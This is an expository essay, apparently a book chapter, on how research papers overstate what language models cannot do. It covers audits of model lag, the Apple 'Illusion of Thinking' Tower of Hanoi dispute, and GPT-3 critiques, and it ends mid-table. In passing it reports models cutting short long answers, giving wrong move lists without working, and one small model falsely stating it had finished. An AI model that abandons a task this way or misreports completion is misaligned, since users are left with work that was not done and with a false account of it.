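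The rule would have helped with his examples, but it doesn't cover the prompt, the sampling or the tools, which mattered less when researchers mostly trained a model for each task. A paper on Heron 2 could satisfy all three parts of the rule without mentioning that the model had to give only its answer.

### Ordinary reasons for citing old failures

Researchers have respectable reasons for doing what Bowman criticised. They cite Jia and Liang for finding the problem first. Analysis takes time, and Bowman accepted that researchers may need an older model to reproduce a known effect. An older model may also be the only one that a small university group can download or afford to test.

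Another reason is that a paper about a new method needs a problem for the method to solve. Its introduction may say that language models struggle with long documents, cite three papers, and then present a technique that helps. Because the paper is mainly about the technique, the claim about the models gets one short sentence.

There are many papers to cite for claims about what language models cannot do. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, searched nearly 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025 and identified 14,648 that discuss limitations of large language models. By early 2025, these made up more than 30% of all papers about such models. The researchers used a language model to classify abstracts and checked it against 445 papers that people had rated. Of these, 277 mentioned a limitation, but 169 of the 277 did so only briefly, "e.g., as justification for a new method",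 in the words of the rating guide.

Many of the 14,648 papers may repeat the same few findings, and even an original finding usually concerns particular models. Dozens of introductions may mention the same limitation but all cite one experiment on a model that nobody uses any more. A reader may then wrongly think that dozens of teams have confirmed the limitation.

A reader who doesn't know the date of the cited experiment will get the wrong idea, though it would be unfair to accuse Linzen or anyone else of trying to mislead. Writing "reading systems from 2017" instead of "current deep learning systems" would avoid that and still give Jia and Liang full credit.

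### How far behind the tested models are

Bowman's sample of ten papers was far too small to measure how common the problem was. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, an open index of academic work, and found 112,303 candidate papers published from January 2022 to April 2026. They then used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 that tested at least one named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result.

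Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5 scores 150 on it. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. They could do this for 12,668 papers, and the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About one paper in six tested the best model available.

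The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers don't report. Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, while assuming a full year lowered it to 3.83.

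In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. This figure doesn't rely on guessed dates, but these papers may not be typical. Medical researchers, for instance, gave a date much more often than researchers who tested coding. It seems safe to conclude that most papers tested models weaker than the best available, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

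Vague model names add to the uncertainty. In their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor counted 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 whose strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older. Only 207 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others gave the model only as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many different models, so the name alone doesn't identify the checkpoint. Gringras and Salahshoor treated it as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they instead took the date into account, the overall median fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points.

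Papers give even less detail about settings. Many recent models can write out long private reasoning before they answer, and users can often turn this mode on or off. Among papers that tested such models, 2.2% of abstracts (23 of 1,044) and 21.2% of full texts (111 of 524) stated which setting the researchers used. So a reader who learns that a model failed a puzzle usually can't find out whether it was able to reason through the problem before answering.

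### How abstracts word their conclusions

Gringras and Salahshoor also looked at whether abstracts drew conclusions about the model tested or about AI in general. In their invented example of a general claim, a study that tested only GPT-4o mini concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". DeepSeek classified the abstracts. The two researchers each labelled a smaller sample, settled their disagreements with help from a language model, and used the resulting 231 labels to correct for DeepSeek's mistakes. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts made a general claim (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). In DeepSeek's uncorrected labels, the odds of such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

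The 52.5% figure covers praise as well as criticism, so it is not the rate of overgeneralised failure. The audit counts "AI shows promise in tutoring" in the same way as "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning". It also groups together claims with very different amounts of support. A team that has tested twenty leading models with good prompts has some basis for a statement about current language models, but the audit would put its abstract in the same category as one based on a single cheap model.

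A narrower measure comes closer to the worst cases. Gringras and Salahshoor counted papers that had three faults together:

- the strongest model tested was at least 12 points behind the best available;
- the elicitation was basic, or the paper didn't say whether the model had reasoning or tools;
- the abstract made a general claim, and the paper had no human comparison.

In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% of the assessable papers met all three conditions. Loosening the last condition to require either a general claim or a missing comparison raised the figure to 36.8%. Both figures include papers with favourable conclusions.

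Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models than papers with positive ones, but after adjusting for field, year and journal, they found that the negative papers' models were 0.29 points closer to the best available model (95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away). People who doubt AI therefore don't seem more prone to testing outdated models than their opponents are.

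The audit also can't show how many of the negative conclusions were false, because Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the experiments. They are clear that a claim isn't necessarily false because the model tested was behind the frontier. If GPT-4o mini fails at some diagnosis, the best model of the day may fail too. The audit does show that papers very often leave out the facts readers need to judge how far a result extends.

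### Newer models and better elicitation under one name

Gringras and Salahshoor call their subject the "publication elicitation gap". They define it as the difference between the AI systems that a paper tested and the ones that a reasonable reader today would take it to be about. They divide it into three parts:

- *Temporal lag*: newer models had come out by the time of the test.
- *Tier lag*: the researchers used a weaker model when the same family included a stronger one of about the same age, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available.
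- *Configuration underspecification*: the paper doesn't report settings such as reasoning, tools or prompts.

The term "elicitation gap" is misleading because temporal lag and tier lag have nothing to do with elicitation in the usual sense. They arise because researchers tested one model rather than another, and no prompt will turn GPT-4o mini into GPT-4o. Someone who hears that the literature has a large "elicitation gap" could easily infer that the old models would have done much better if researchers had prompted them better, and so credit those models with the abilities of new ones across thousands of papers.

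The main measurement doesn't support that inference. For each benchmark, the Epoch index uses a model's highest score across the settings people have tried. The median gap of 10.45 points therefore compares different models, each at roughly its best, and doesn't measure how much any model lost through poor prompting. Gringras and Salahshoor also report the parts of the gap separately and decline to add them up, so the problem is mostly the name.

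However, one of Gringras and Salahshoor's illustrations mixes changes of model with changes of setting. It starts with a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems, and reduces it in nine steps to 9.9%. The step labelled "reasoning" also replaces Claude Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4, and the step labelled "tools" also replaces Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, although the labels suggest that a single model lost its advantages one at a time. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge these changes and describe the final score as a stylised figure that nobody measured. To find out how much a setting matters, researchers have to keep the weights the same, as OpenAI did when it changed the harness for GPT-5.6 Sol.

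### Slow journals or old models

The lag could exist because research takes time. Developers may release several models while a paper is under review, and a clinical trial takes longer still. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) tested this explanation in medicine in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, and measured the time from the release of the newest model named in each record to the record's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

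Some increase was inevitable unless researchers changed models, because a discontinued model gets one quarter older every quarter. To allow for this, Bin Tareaf and colleagues worked out what would have happened if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023. The lag would then have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It actually grew by 0.329. The share of the drift that researchers avoided by moving to newer models was therefore

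1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 0.56.

Medical researchers did change models, but at only a little over half the speed needed to stop the lag from growing.

Randomised trials, which usually give the strongest evidence about a treatment or tool, were especially far behind. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. But slow trials may not be the main cause, because among papers that named a model family still in development, trials lagged no further behind than other studies. The big difference was that 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints.

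This suggests that researchers could reduce the lag by choosing newer models, without rushing their trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues propose designing a trial so that the team can replace the model part way through. The evidence is thin, though, since only 22 of the trials named a model family still in development. The study was also based only on titles and abstracts, and a lag could be calculated for only half of its records. Because "ChatGPT" was grouped with GPT-3.5, some trials of newer models may have been counted as trials of an old one.

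The two large studies measured different things. Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted the time until publication, including peer review, while Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the difference in ability on the day of the test. If researchers tested the best model available and then waited two years for a journal to publish the result, their paper would be very late by the first measure but fully up to date by the second. Their experiment would still be sound, but a title like "Language models cannot diagnose rashes" would be out of date by then.

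### Keeping a claim up to date

An old experiment doesn't become wrong when a new model comes out. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, distinguishes the age of the model from "claim currency", or how well the evidence still supports the conclusion. A claim about which model is best may hold only until the next release, while a finding about whether students trust a chatbot may hold much longer, although it too depends partly on the chatbot.

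Iacono examined 40 papers and other records that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each record had a median age of 281 days. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, but three preprints that appeared on the same day used models between 455 and 722 days old. Only seven of the 40 identified the exact version of a model, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the records himself to cover a wide variety of research and coded them alone, so these figures don't measure how common each practice is elsewhere.

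The more useful part of his paper is a set of six practices for authors:

1. Decide what kind of claim the paper makes. It might be an observation about one date, a claim about what current models can do, a description of a product's behaviour, or a finding about people that should outlast the model.
2. Record the exact model, the settings and the dates of the tests.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note about relevant models that have come out since the tests.
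4. If the main claim is important and likely to change, choose a small number of telling cases in advance and try them on a successor.
5. Publish any new results as a dated addition, and leave the original analysis as it was.
6. State what would prompt another update, and put the date and conditions into the wording of the claim.

The fourth practice takes much less work than repeating a whole study after every release, though Iacono hasn't tested whether a few cases reliably predict the full result. If Heron 3 solved the five timetable puzzles that were hardest for Heron 2, that would be good reason to withdraw a claim about what current models can't do, but Heron 2's score would still be valid.

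Gringras and Salahshoor propose their own 13-item checklist. They want journals to reject any paper that omits the exact version of the model, the range of models the claim is meant to cover, or whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting this would take about 500 characters. Neither proposal would stop authors from exaggerating, but either would let readers notice it.

### Summaries that broaden the claim

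Even a carefully worded finding can become a general claim when someone else summarises it. Journalists have long done this in headlines, and many people now ask chatbots to summarise papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for changes such as turning a past-tense result about a study's participants into a present-tense generalisation.

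Most of the models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. For texts that also had human-written summaries, Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

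A summary of this kind could turn "GPT-4o mini missed 40% of the fractures in our sample" into "AI misses fractures". The evidence is indirect, because Peters and Chin-Yee studied summaries of research in medicine and other sciences, not of research on language models in particular. They tested ten models that were available by early 2025, so their paper doesn't show that chatbots in general can't summarise science accurately. Someone would have to repeat the test to find out whether the models of late 2026 make the same errors.

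### Rewriting an abstract

Suppose the tester who gave Heron 2 the railway puzzles ends an abstract with this sentence:

> Our results show that large language models cannot plan.

Changing the subject to "Heron 2" would help, but "Heron 2 cannot plan" still goes far beyond the test. It covers every prompt and every kind of planning. A version that claims only what the tester found might read:

> In March 2026 we gave Heron 2 (version 2.1, without tools) fifty puzzles that required finding the quickest route through a timetable of forty trains. We told it to reply with only the answer, and it solved four. We wrote the puzzles before testing any model. We tried no other prompts or models, and more capable models were available at the time.

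The past tense in "solved four" limits the claim to what happened on one occasion, without any claim about what could have happened. Readers can tell from the remark about when the tester wrote the puzzles that they weren't selected for Heron 2's failures on them. The last sentence covers the rest of Bowman's rule and identifies the obvious experiments that remain to be done.

A tester who still believes the problem is more general can say so in a separate sentence, so that readers can tell the result from the guess: "We suspect that other current models would also do badly without room to write out their working, but we have not tested this."

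The new version is much longer, and many journals limit the length of an abstract. If there is room for only one sentence, it could be:

> In March 2026, Heron 2 solved 4 of 50 timetable puzzles when told to give only the answer.

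## The Tower of Hanoi dispute, premise by premise

In June 2025, a paper by six researchers at Apple started a public argument about whether language models can reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. They chose puzzles because they could make each one harder without changing its rules, and because a program could check every move. There were four:

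- *Tower of Hanoi*: a stack of n discs of different sizes sits on the first of three pegs. The player moves the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.
- *Checker Jumping*: n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them. They have to swap sides by sliding or jumping, and may not move backwards.
- *River Crossing*: n actors and their n agents cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
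- *Blocks World*: the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The Tower of Hanoi gets long very quickly. Before the largest disc can move, the player has to shift the other n − 1 discs to the spare peg, and then has to shift them all again to put them on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1,

which works out at 2ⁿ − 1. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

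Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. An attempt failed if it contained one wrong move. They also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek that answer without reasoning at length first.

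On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both scored almost zero on hard ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five discs but failed with eight. On other puzzles, the models failed at much shorter solutions. They mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and Checker Jumping with four checkers a side, which takes 24.

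Two other results seemed especially odd. The models at first wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but they wrote less near the size where they started to fail, even though they were mostly far below the token limit. This was clearest in o3-mini. When Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, the models still failed at about the same sizes.

### From five set-ups to "current approaches"

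The paper first concludes that the models tested "still fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". A few sentences later, it suggests that "current approaches may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The first statement already generalises from four puzzles to reasoning. The second also generalises from a handful of checkpoints to a way of building models, which puts it near the top of the ladder of denials.

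The word "may" makes this a suggestion, and Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles cover only "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". They also softened their wording slightly, from "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities" in the abstract on Apple's website to "questions about their reasoning capabilities" in the revised paper.

The scientist Gary Marcus drew a much broader conclusion in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*. He noted that Claude could barely manage seven discs, then called it embarrassing that "LLMs cannot reliably solve Hanoi". He argued that models like Claude or o3 had only a remote chance of becoming artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that anyone who saw language models as a direct route to an AGI that could transform society was kidding themselves. But he also wrote that neural networks and deep learning were not dead, and that other forms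 of deep learning might eventually do better.

### The impossible crossings

The clearest fault was in River Crossing. Under these rules, a two-person boat can get at most three pairs across, a three-person boat at most five, and a four-person boat any number. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* that the original experiments still used a three-person boat when there were more than five pairs. The models therefore scored zero on puzzles that had no solution.

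Some readers wondered whether the experiments had used that boat. The main text gave a capacity of three for all the larger puzzles, but a remark in the appendix seemed to apply this only up to five pairs, which would make sense if the experiments used a bigger boat for six or more. The revised paper doesn't settle the matter. In it, Shojaee and colleagues say that six or more pairs need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle, so they have kept only the smaller cases. They add that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards anyway. This is a good reply, because three pairs can cross in a boat for two.

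Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only crossings that have a solution. It had little trouble with the boat for two, and it reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. Moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, but the method is simple. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and they repeat this, so no actor ever leaves their own agent. The number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty, as Gemini had much more trouble with four and five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences work.

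A researcher who reran some of the tests also reported that models seemed to do much better on three pairs when the prompt used an older name for the puzzle, such as "jealous husbands", instead of actors and agents. Such a success refutes the claim that the model fails under every prompt. But the models sometimes gave the right final answer despite errors in their working, which suggests that they were reproducing a solution from their training data. They also failed Harding and Sharadin's test for genuine ability, because their answers changed under irrelevant rewording.

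### Room for the answer

Many critics blamed the length of the answers. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write. Twelve discs therefore need 40,950 tokens, which is within the 64,000-token limit, but thirteen need 81,910. No model with that limit could list the moves for thirteen discs, even if it had a correct method. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point and removed everything above twelve discs.

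But eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens. Marcus makes this objection in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before they ran out of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move with eight discs usually came after about 40 of the 255 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports another test, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, in which no answer was cut short.

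A better version of the objection is that the models declined to write such long answers. Lawsen cites an output in which a model described the pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long". The researcher who reran the tests found that with nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would say the task needed too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then write a wrong list of moves without working through them. This could explain why the amount of working fell as the towers grew. It would also mean that the models barely tried to solve some of the puzzles they failed at nine or more discs.

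Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new request started from the position the last one reached, so the model never had to write a long answer. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten discs, and Gemini still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies taking turns did even worse. They had trouble with just four discs and often made legal moves back and forth without making progress. Answer length therefore wasn't the only problem, at least for Gemini.

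Lawsen instead asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They did this with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen couldn't afford enough trials for a firm result. Because the task was different, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success isn't clearly a reversal of its result in Apple's test, even though its weights were the same. Writing the program shows that a model can state the solution, while Apple's test required it to carry the solution out. The program is also in many textbooks, so a model could write it from memory.

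Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's comment, and an early version got the token arithmetic wrong. Marcus called the comment an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. The researcher who reran the tests also thought it sloppy, because it made unsupported claims about how hard two of the puzzles are in theory. None of this affects the point about impossible crossings, which anyone can check.

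### Slips that add up

Shojaee and colleagues took the sudden fall in accuracy as a sign of a basic limit. However, accuracy can also fall steeply if a model makes occasional slips throughout. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes an n-disc tower with probability

P(n) = p^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Discs | Moves | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
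| 5 | 31 | 0.73 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |
| 7 | 127 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time on each move has a 77% chance of solving the puzzle with eight discs and a 2% chance with twelve, although it does the same thing at each move. So a steep fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model has stopped reasoning, or that it never reasoned.

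In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) give the same formula and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. But they also propose that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt fall points to pattern matching. By their own formula, a system that follows the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate would fail this test.

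The formula doesn't fit all of Apple's results. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so it should roughly square the chance of success. Marcus puts Claude's accuracy at a little under 80% with seven discs, which would make it about 60% with eight, but Claude solved hardly any eight-disc towers. If Claude's error rate per move were constant, its first mistake would also come after about the same number of moves in a tall tower as in a short one. Yet Claude could get past 100 moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

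Claude's error rate must therefore have risen with the height of the tower. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a failure to apply a method consistently. From nine discs upwards, Claude may have failed because it had stopped working through the moves, but that doesn't explain the failures at eight.

DeepSeek-R1 fits the formula better. It solved 18.2% of its eight-disk towers and none of its nine-disk towers. Squaring 18.2% gives a success rate of about 3%, and at that rate there is a more than 40% chance that 25 attempts would all fail.

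Shojaee and colleagues object that slips in sampling can't be the main cause, because R1 still failed when they set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the highest-scoring token. It did worse at that setting, failing at eight discs. This rules out bad luck in the choice of tokens but not slips, since the highest-scoring token may itself be wrong at one move in a few hundred. Changing this one setting also made a large difference in Blocks World with four blocks, where R1 collapsed at temperature zero but got 44.1% right with ordinary sampling.

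Slips don't explain the failures on short puzzles well. To fail 95% of the time at a 24-move puzzle through slips alone, a model would have to get about one move in nine wrong, yet Claude could make 31 Hanoi moves almost perfectly. In Checker Jumping and River Crossing, the player has to search for a sequence that doesn't lead to a dead end, and the models apparently couldn't find one. These results are probably the best evidence in Apple's paper, and Lawsen's comment doesn't discuss Checker Jumping.

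### Following a given algorithm

Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, said the argument was about more than whether models solve the puzzle, and pointed to the experiment that supplied the algorithm. In a message that Marcus quotes, he wrote that the model only had to follow the steps, and that having them did not help it at all. From this and the models' written working, he concluded that "their process is not logical and intelligent". The argument is that finding a solution should take much more work than carrying one out, so a model that still fails when given the method must have trouble following steps.

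Critics replied that the models already knew the Hanoi algorithm, so including it in the prompt gave them no new information. If the models failed because they made slips over hundreds of moves, a reminder of the method would not help. Shojaee and colleagues answered by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again saw no improvement.

However, the algorithm they gave for Checker Jumping tells the model to try every possible move at each position and to go back when it reaches a dead end. It doesn't list the steps to the solution, so a model following it still has to do the whole search, which can take far more than 24 steps. The Hanoi algorithm does determine every move, but it works by repeatedly calling itself, so the model has to remember where it is in a series of nested tasks. The prompt also says only that the model "can use" the algorithm.

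Newer experiments separate these difficulties better. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives the model a rule for finding each move directly. The model writes the number of the move in binary, and the position of the last 1 gives the disc to move. For example, 12 is 1100, whose last 1 is third from the right, so the twelfth move uses the third-smallest disc. The test also shuffles the labels on the discs, which makes a memorised list useless, and requires only the first 30 moves of a ten-disc tower. A failure there would be much better evidence that a model can't follow a rule than a failure somewhere in the 1,023 moves of the full solution.

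*LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and asks for the position after every move, which makes it possible to tell whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the discs. It also compares asking for a single long answer with showing the model only the current position and asking for one move.

### Whether a reasoner should manage eight discs anyway

Marcus's most important reply doesn't depend on why the models failed. He thinks a general intelligence ought to be able to run a simple, well-known algorithm without mistakes. Ordinary programs have solved the Tower of Hanoi since 1957. If a model can't do that reliably, he sees no reason to trust it with military strategy or molecular biology, where the problems are much harder and less well defined.

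Marcus himself raised the objection that many people also make mistakes with eight discs. He answered that people invented computers to avoid such mistakes, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine. That is a reasonable thing to want from AGI. But if people can reason in general and still fail at eight discs, a model that fails there may also be able to reason in general. Its failure shows only that it is unreliable at long, repetitive tasks, and Apple's results support that conclusion well. They also support his more modest claim that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms.

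Marcus argues that solving the puzzle with code shouldn't count, and so do Shojaee and colleagues. Both compare the model to a student who has to integrate by hand in an exam and can't complain that software would give the answer at once, because the teacher wants to find out what the student understands. Shojaee and colleagues also doubt that a model could use tools well on hard problems if it can't reliably follow steps unaided. But an exam that required a thousand lines of arithmetic would mostly show which students were careful, and a teacher can test understanding without it. Marcus regards the success with code as a victory for his view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Whether a language model that runs code still belongs to the same paradigm is a separate dispute.

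He also agreed that larger models might do better, but complained that nobody can tell in advance how large a model has to be for a given problem, and that success at six discs may give a false impression of mastery. This is a good reason to test a model at the size of problem one cares about, but it doesn't show that language models will always fail at eight discs, and he accepted that a larger one might succeed.

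### Later tests of the same puzzles

Small models still make obvious mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B at a seven-disc tower. The model made 22 correct moves, put disc 5 on top of disc 3, continued with illegal moves, and then stated that it had finished. It had written fewer than half of the 127 moves the puzzle requires.

The pattern that Shojaee and colleagues found in models from early 2025 also appears in later, more capable ones. Utsho and colleagues tested six reasoning models from late 2025, among them GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. They report that accuracy was high on easy versions but fell rapidly, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle, and that working for longer did not reliably help. This is compatible with progress,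 since each generation may fail at a larger size than the last.

The random seed can also matter here. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained small models with a memory tool on towers of up to eight discs, then tested them on taller ones. The results depended so heavily on the seed that the study trained ten copies of some models.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that completed the more than one million moves needed to solve a twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. A single model would need an error rate of at most about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of doing this in one pass. The paper attributes the earlier collapse to an underlying tendency to make errors, and leaves open what that implies about whether a model is really reasoning.

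The table sets these results against the ladder of denials.

| Result | Denial it bears on |
|---|---|
| Apple's models fail at eight discs | Establishes that these checkpoints failed in that set-up. R1's occasional successes rule out complete inability, but they are not reliable enough to refute a denial. |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails even a few moves at a time | Makes it more likely that this checkpoint fails under every affordable elicitation. |
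| Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a program for 15 discs | Refutes "fails under every elicitation" only if writing the program counts as doing the task. |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro solves crossings with a boat for two | Refutes "every current model fails" for those crossings, but not the denial about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. |
| GPT-5 Pro and others fail on larger puzzles | Supports "every current model fails" for late 2025, at those sizes and in the set-ups tried. |
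| A system completes a million steps | Refutes the denials about the whole method for the Tower of Hanoi, if the harness counts as elicitation and the cost is within the budget. |

The conditions in the last row matter. If very elaborate scaffolding makes a new model, as Harding and Sharadin allow, Marcus can say that the system succeeded but the language models inside it did not. A budget that covers 255 separate requests for eight discs may also not cover a million for twenty, although the models Apple tested already failed at eight.

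## When a newer model's success is credited to better prompting

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at eight discs in Apple's test. If a current model solves the same tower, someone will probably say that the old one could have done so too, and that Apple's researchers just didn't know how to ask. The argument goes like this:

1. Model A failed at the task.
2. Its successor B succeeded.
3. So A could do it all along, and its testers elicited it badly.

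This is a misattributed success. The conclusion follows only if B's new weights made no difference, but developers spend a great deal of money training a successor because they want it to do things the old model couldn't.

B's success is still some evidence about A. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 0.20 probability that Heron 2 has a hidden ability to solve the timetable puzzles. If it does, Heron 3 very probably has the ability too (say 0.95), since successors seldom lose a skill. If it doesn't, Heron 3 may have learnt the skill in training, with probability g. Once Heron 3 has succeeded,

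P(hidden ability | success) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × g).

Ben's probability rises only to 0.28 if g is 0.6, but to 0.70 if g is 0.1. So a newer model's success is good evidence of a hidden ability in the older one only when new models rarely learn new skills, and language models have recently learnt new skills very fast.

B's success can refute an explanation of A's failure, as well as the broad claim that no model of this kind will ever do the task. If a critic said that A failed because it merely predicts text, and B works the same way, then predicting text can't be enough to cause the failure. But this assumes that B faced the same difficulty as A. If the critic's questions were published before B was trained, its training data may include them and the right answers, so new questions of the same kind are a better test.

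### GPT-3 and its critics

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published a set of simple questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 had answered badly. GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters, came out a few months later, and people gave it the same questions. One forum commenter reported that it answered them all well, though one answer may have needed a second try, and concluded that Marcus had been wrong. Gwern Branwen, a writer who ran many early experiments with GPT-3, had already run a more thorough test and got similar results.

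GPT-3's answers count against any claim that models of this kind could never handle such questions, but GPT-2 still failed on them. *My Bet*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the evidence properly. It describes a cycle in which a critic finds trivial tasks that a new model fails, says they require true intelligence, and then sees a bigger model do them. This argument is about what larger models can learn, and it doesn't assume that the smaller ones already had the ability.

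Marcus and Davis then tested GPT-3 itself. Their *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) lists 157 tests from August of that year. OpenAI had refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests for them, all at temperature zero and all but nine a second time with some randomness. In one, the reader has poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and is very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story by having the reader drink it and die. The resulting article, *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review, claimed in its subtitle that the model "has no idea what it's talking about".

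Marcus and Davis openly said that they designed their questions to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped those that the game handled sensibly. They kept no record of the dropped questions. Bowman warned about this kind of selection, which means the tests can't show how often GPT-3 failed at ordinary questions of this sort.

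The prompt's wording may also have contributed to the failure. GPT-3 continued texts, and a text in which someone suspiciously sniffs a drink reads like a story about poisoning. A model could have learned that grape juice is harmless and still write a death scene. Branwen summarized this by saying that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence.

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and it answered two. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, then wrote a prompt with examples in which the reply to a silly question was "yo be real". With those examples, the same model gave that reply to nonsense and still answered sensible questions. GPT-3 could tell the two apart, at least much of the time, but nothing in Lacker's prompt indicated that it should object to a question.

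Other apparent reversals are weaker. One person asked AI Dungeon a question about cookies twenty times before getting the answer they wanted, and most of the other attempts gave a different one. A model with a 5% chance of giving some answer has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of giving it at least once in twenty tries. The person had shown only that the model could produce the answer, which falls far short of doing the task reliably.

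By 2022, it was harder to tell which model people were testing. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes retrying a made-up correlation between Donald Trump's tweets and the prices of corn and krill. GPT-3 had earlier invented reasons for such correlations, but now it replied every time that there was no known reason. A change of model could explain this without the misconduct the title hints at. In January 2022, OpenAI had made InstructGPT, a further-trained version of GPT-3, the default for its customers, though many people still called it GPT-3.

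| Episode | What changed | What it shows about the earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
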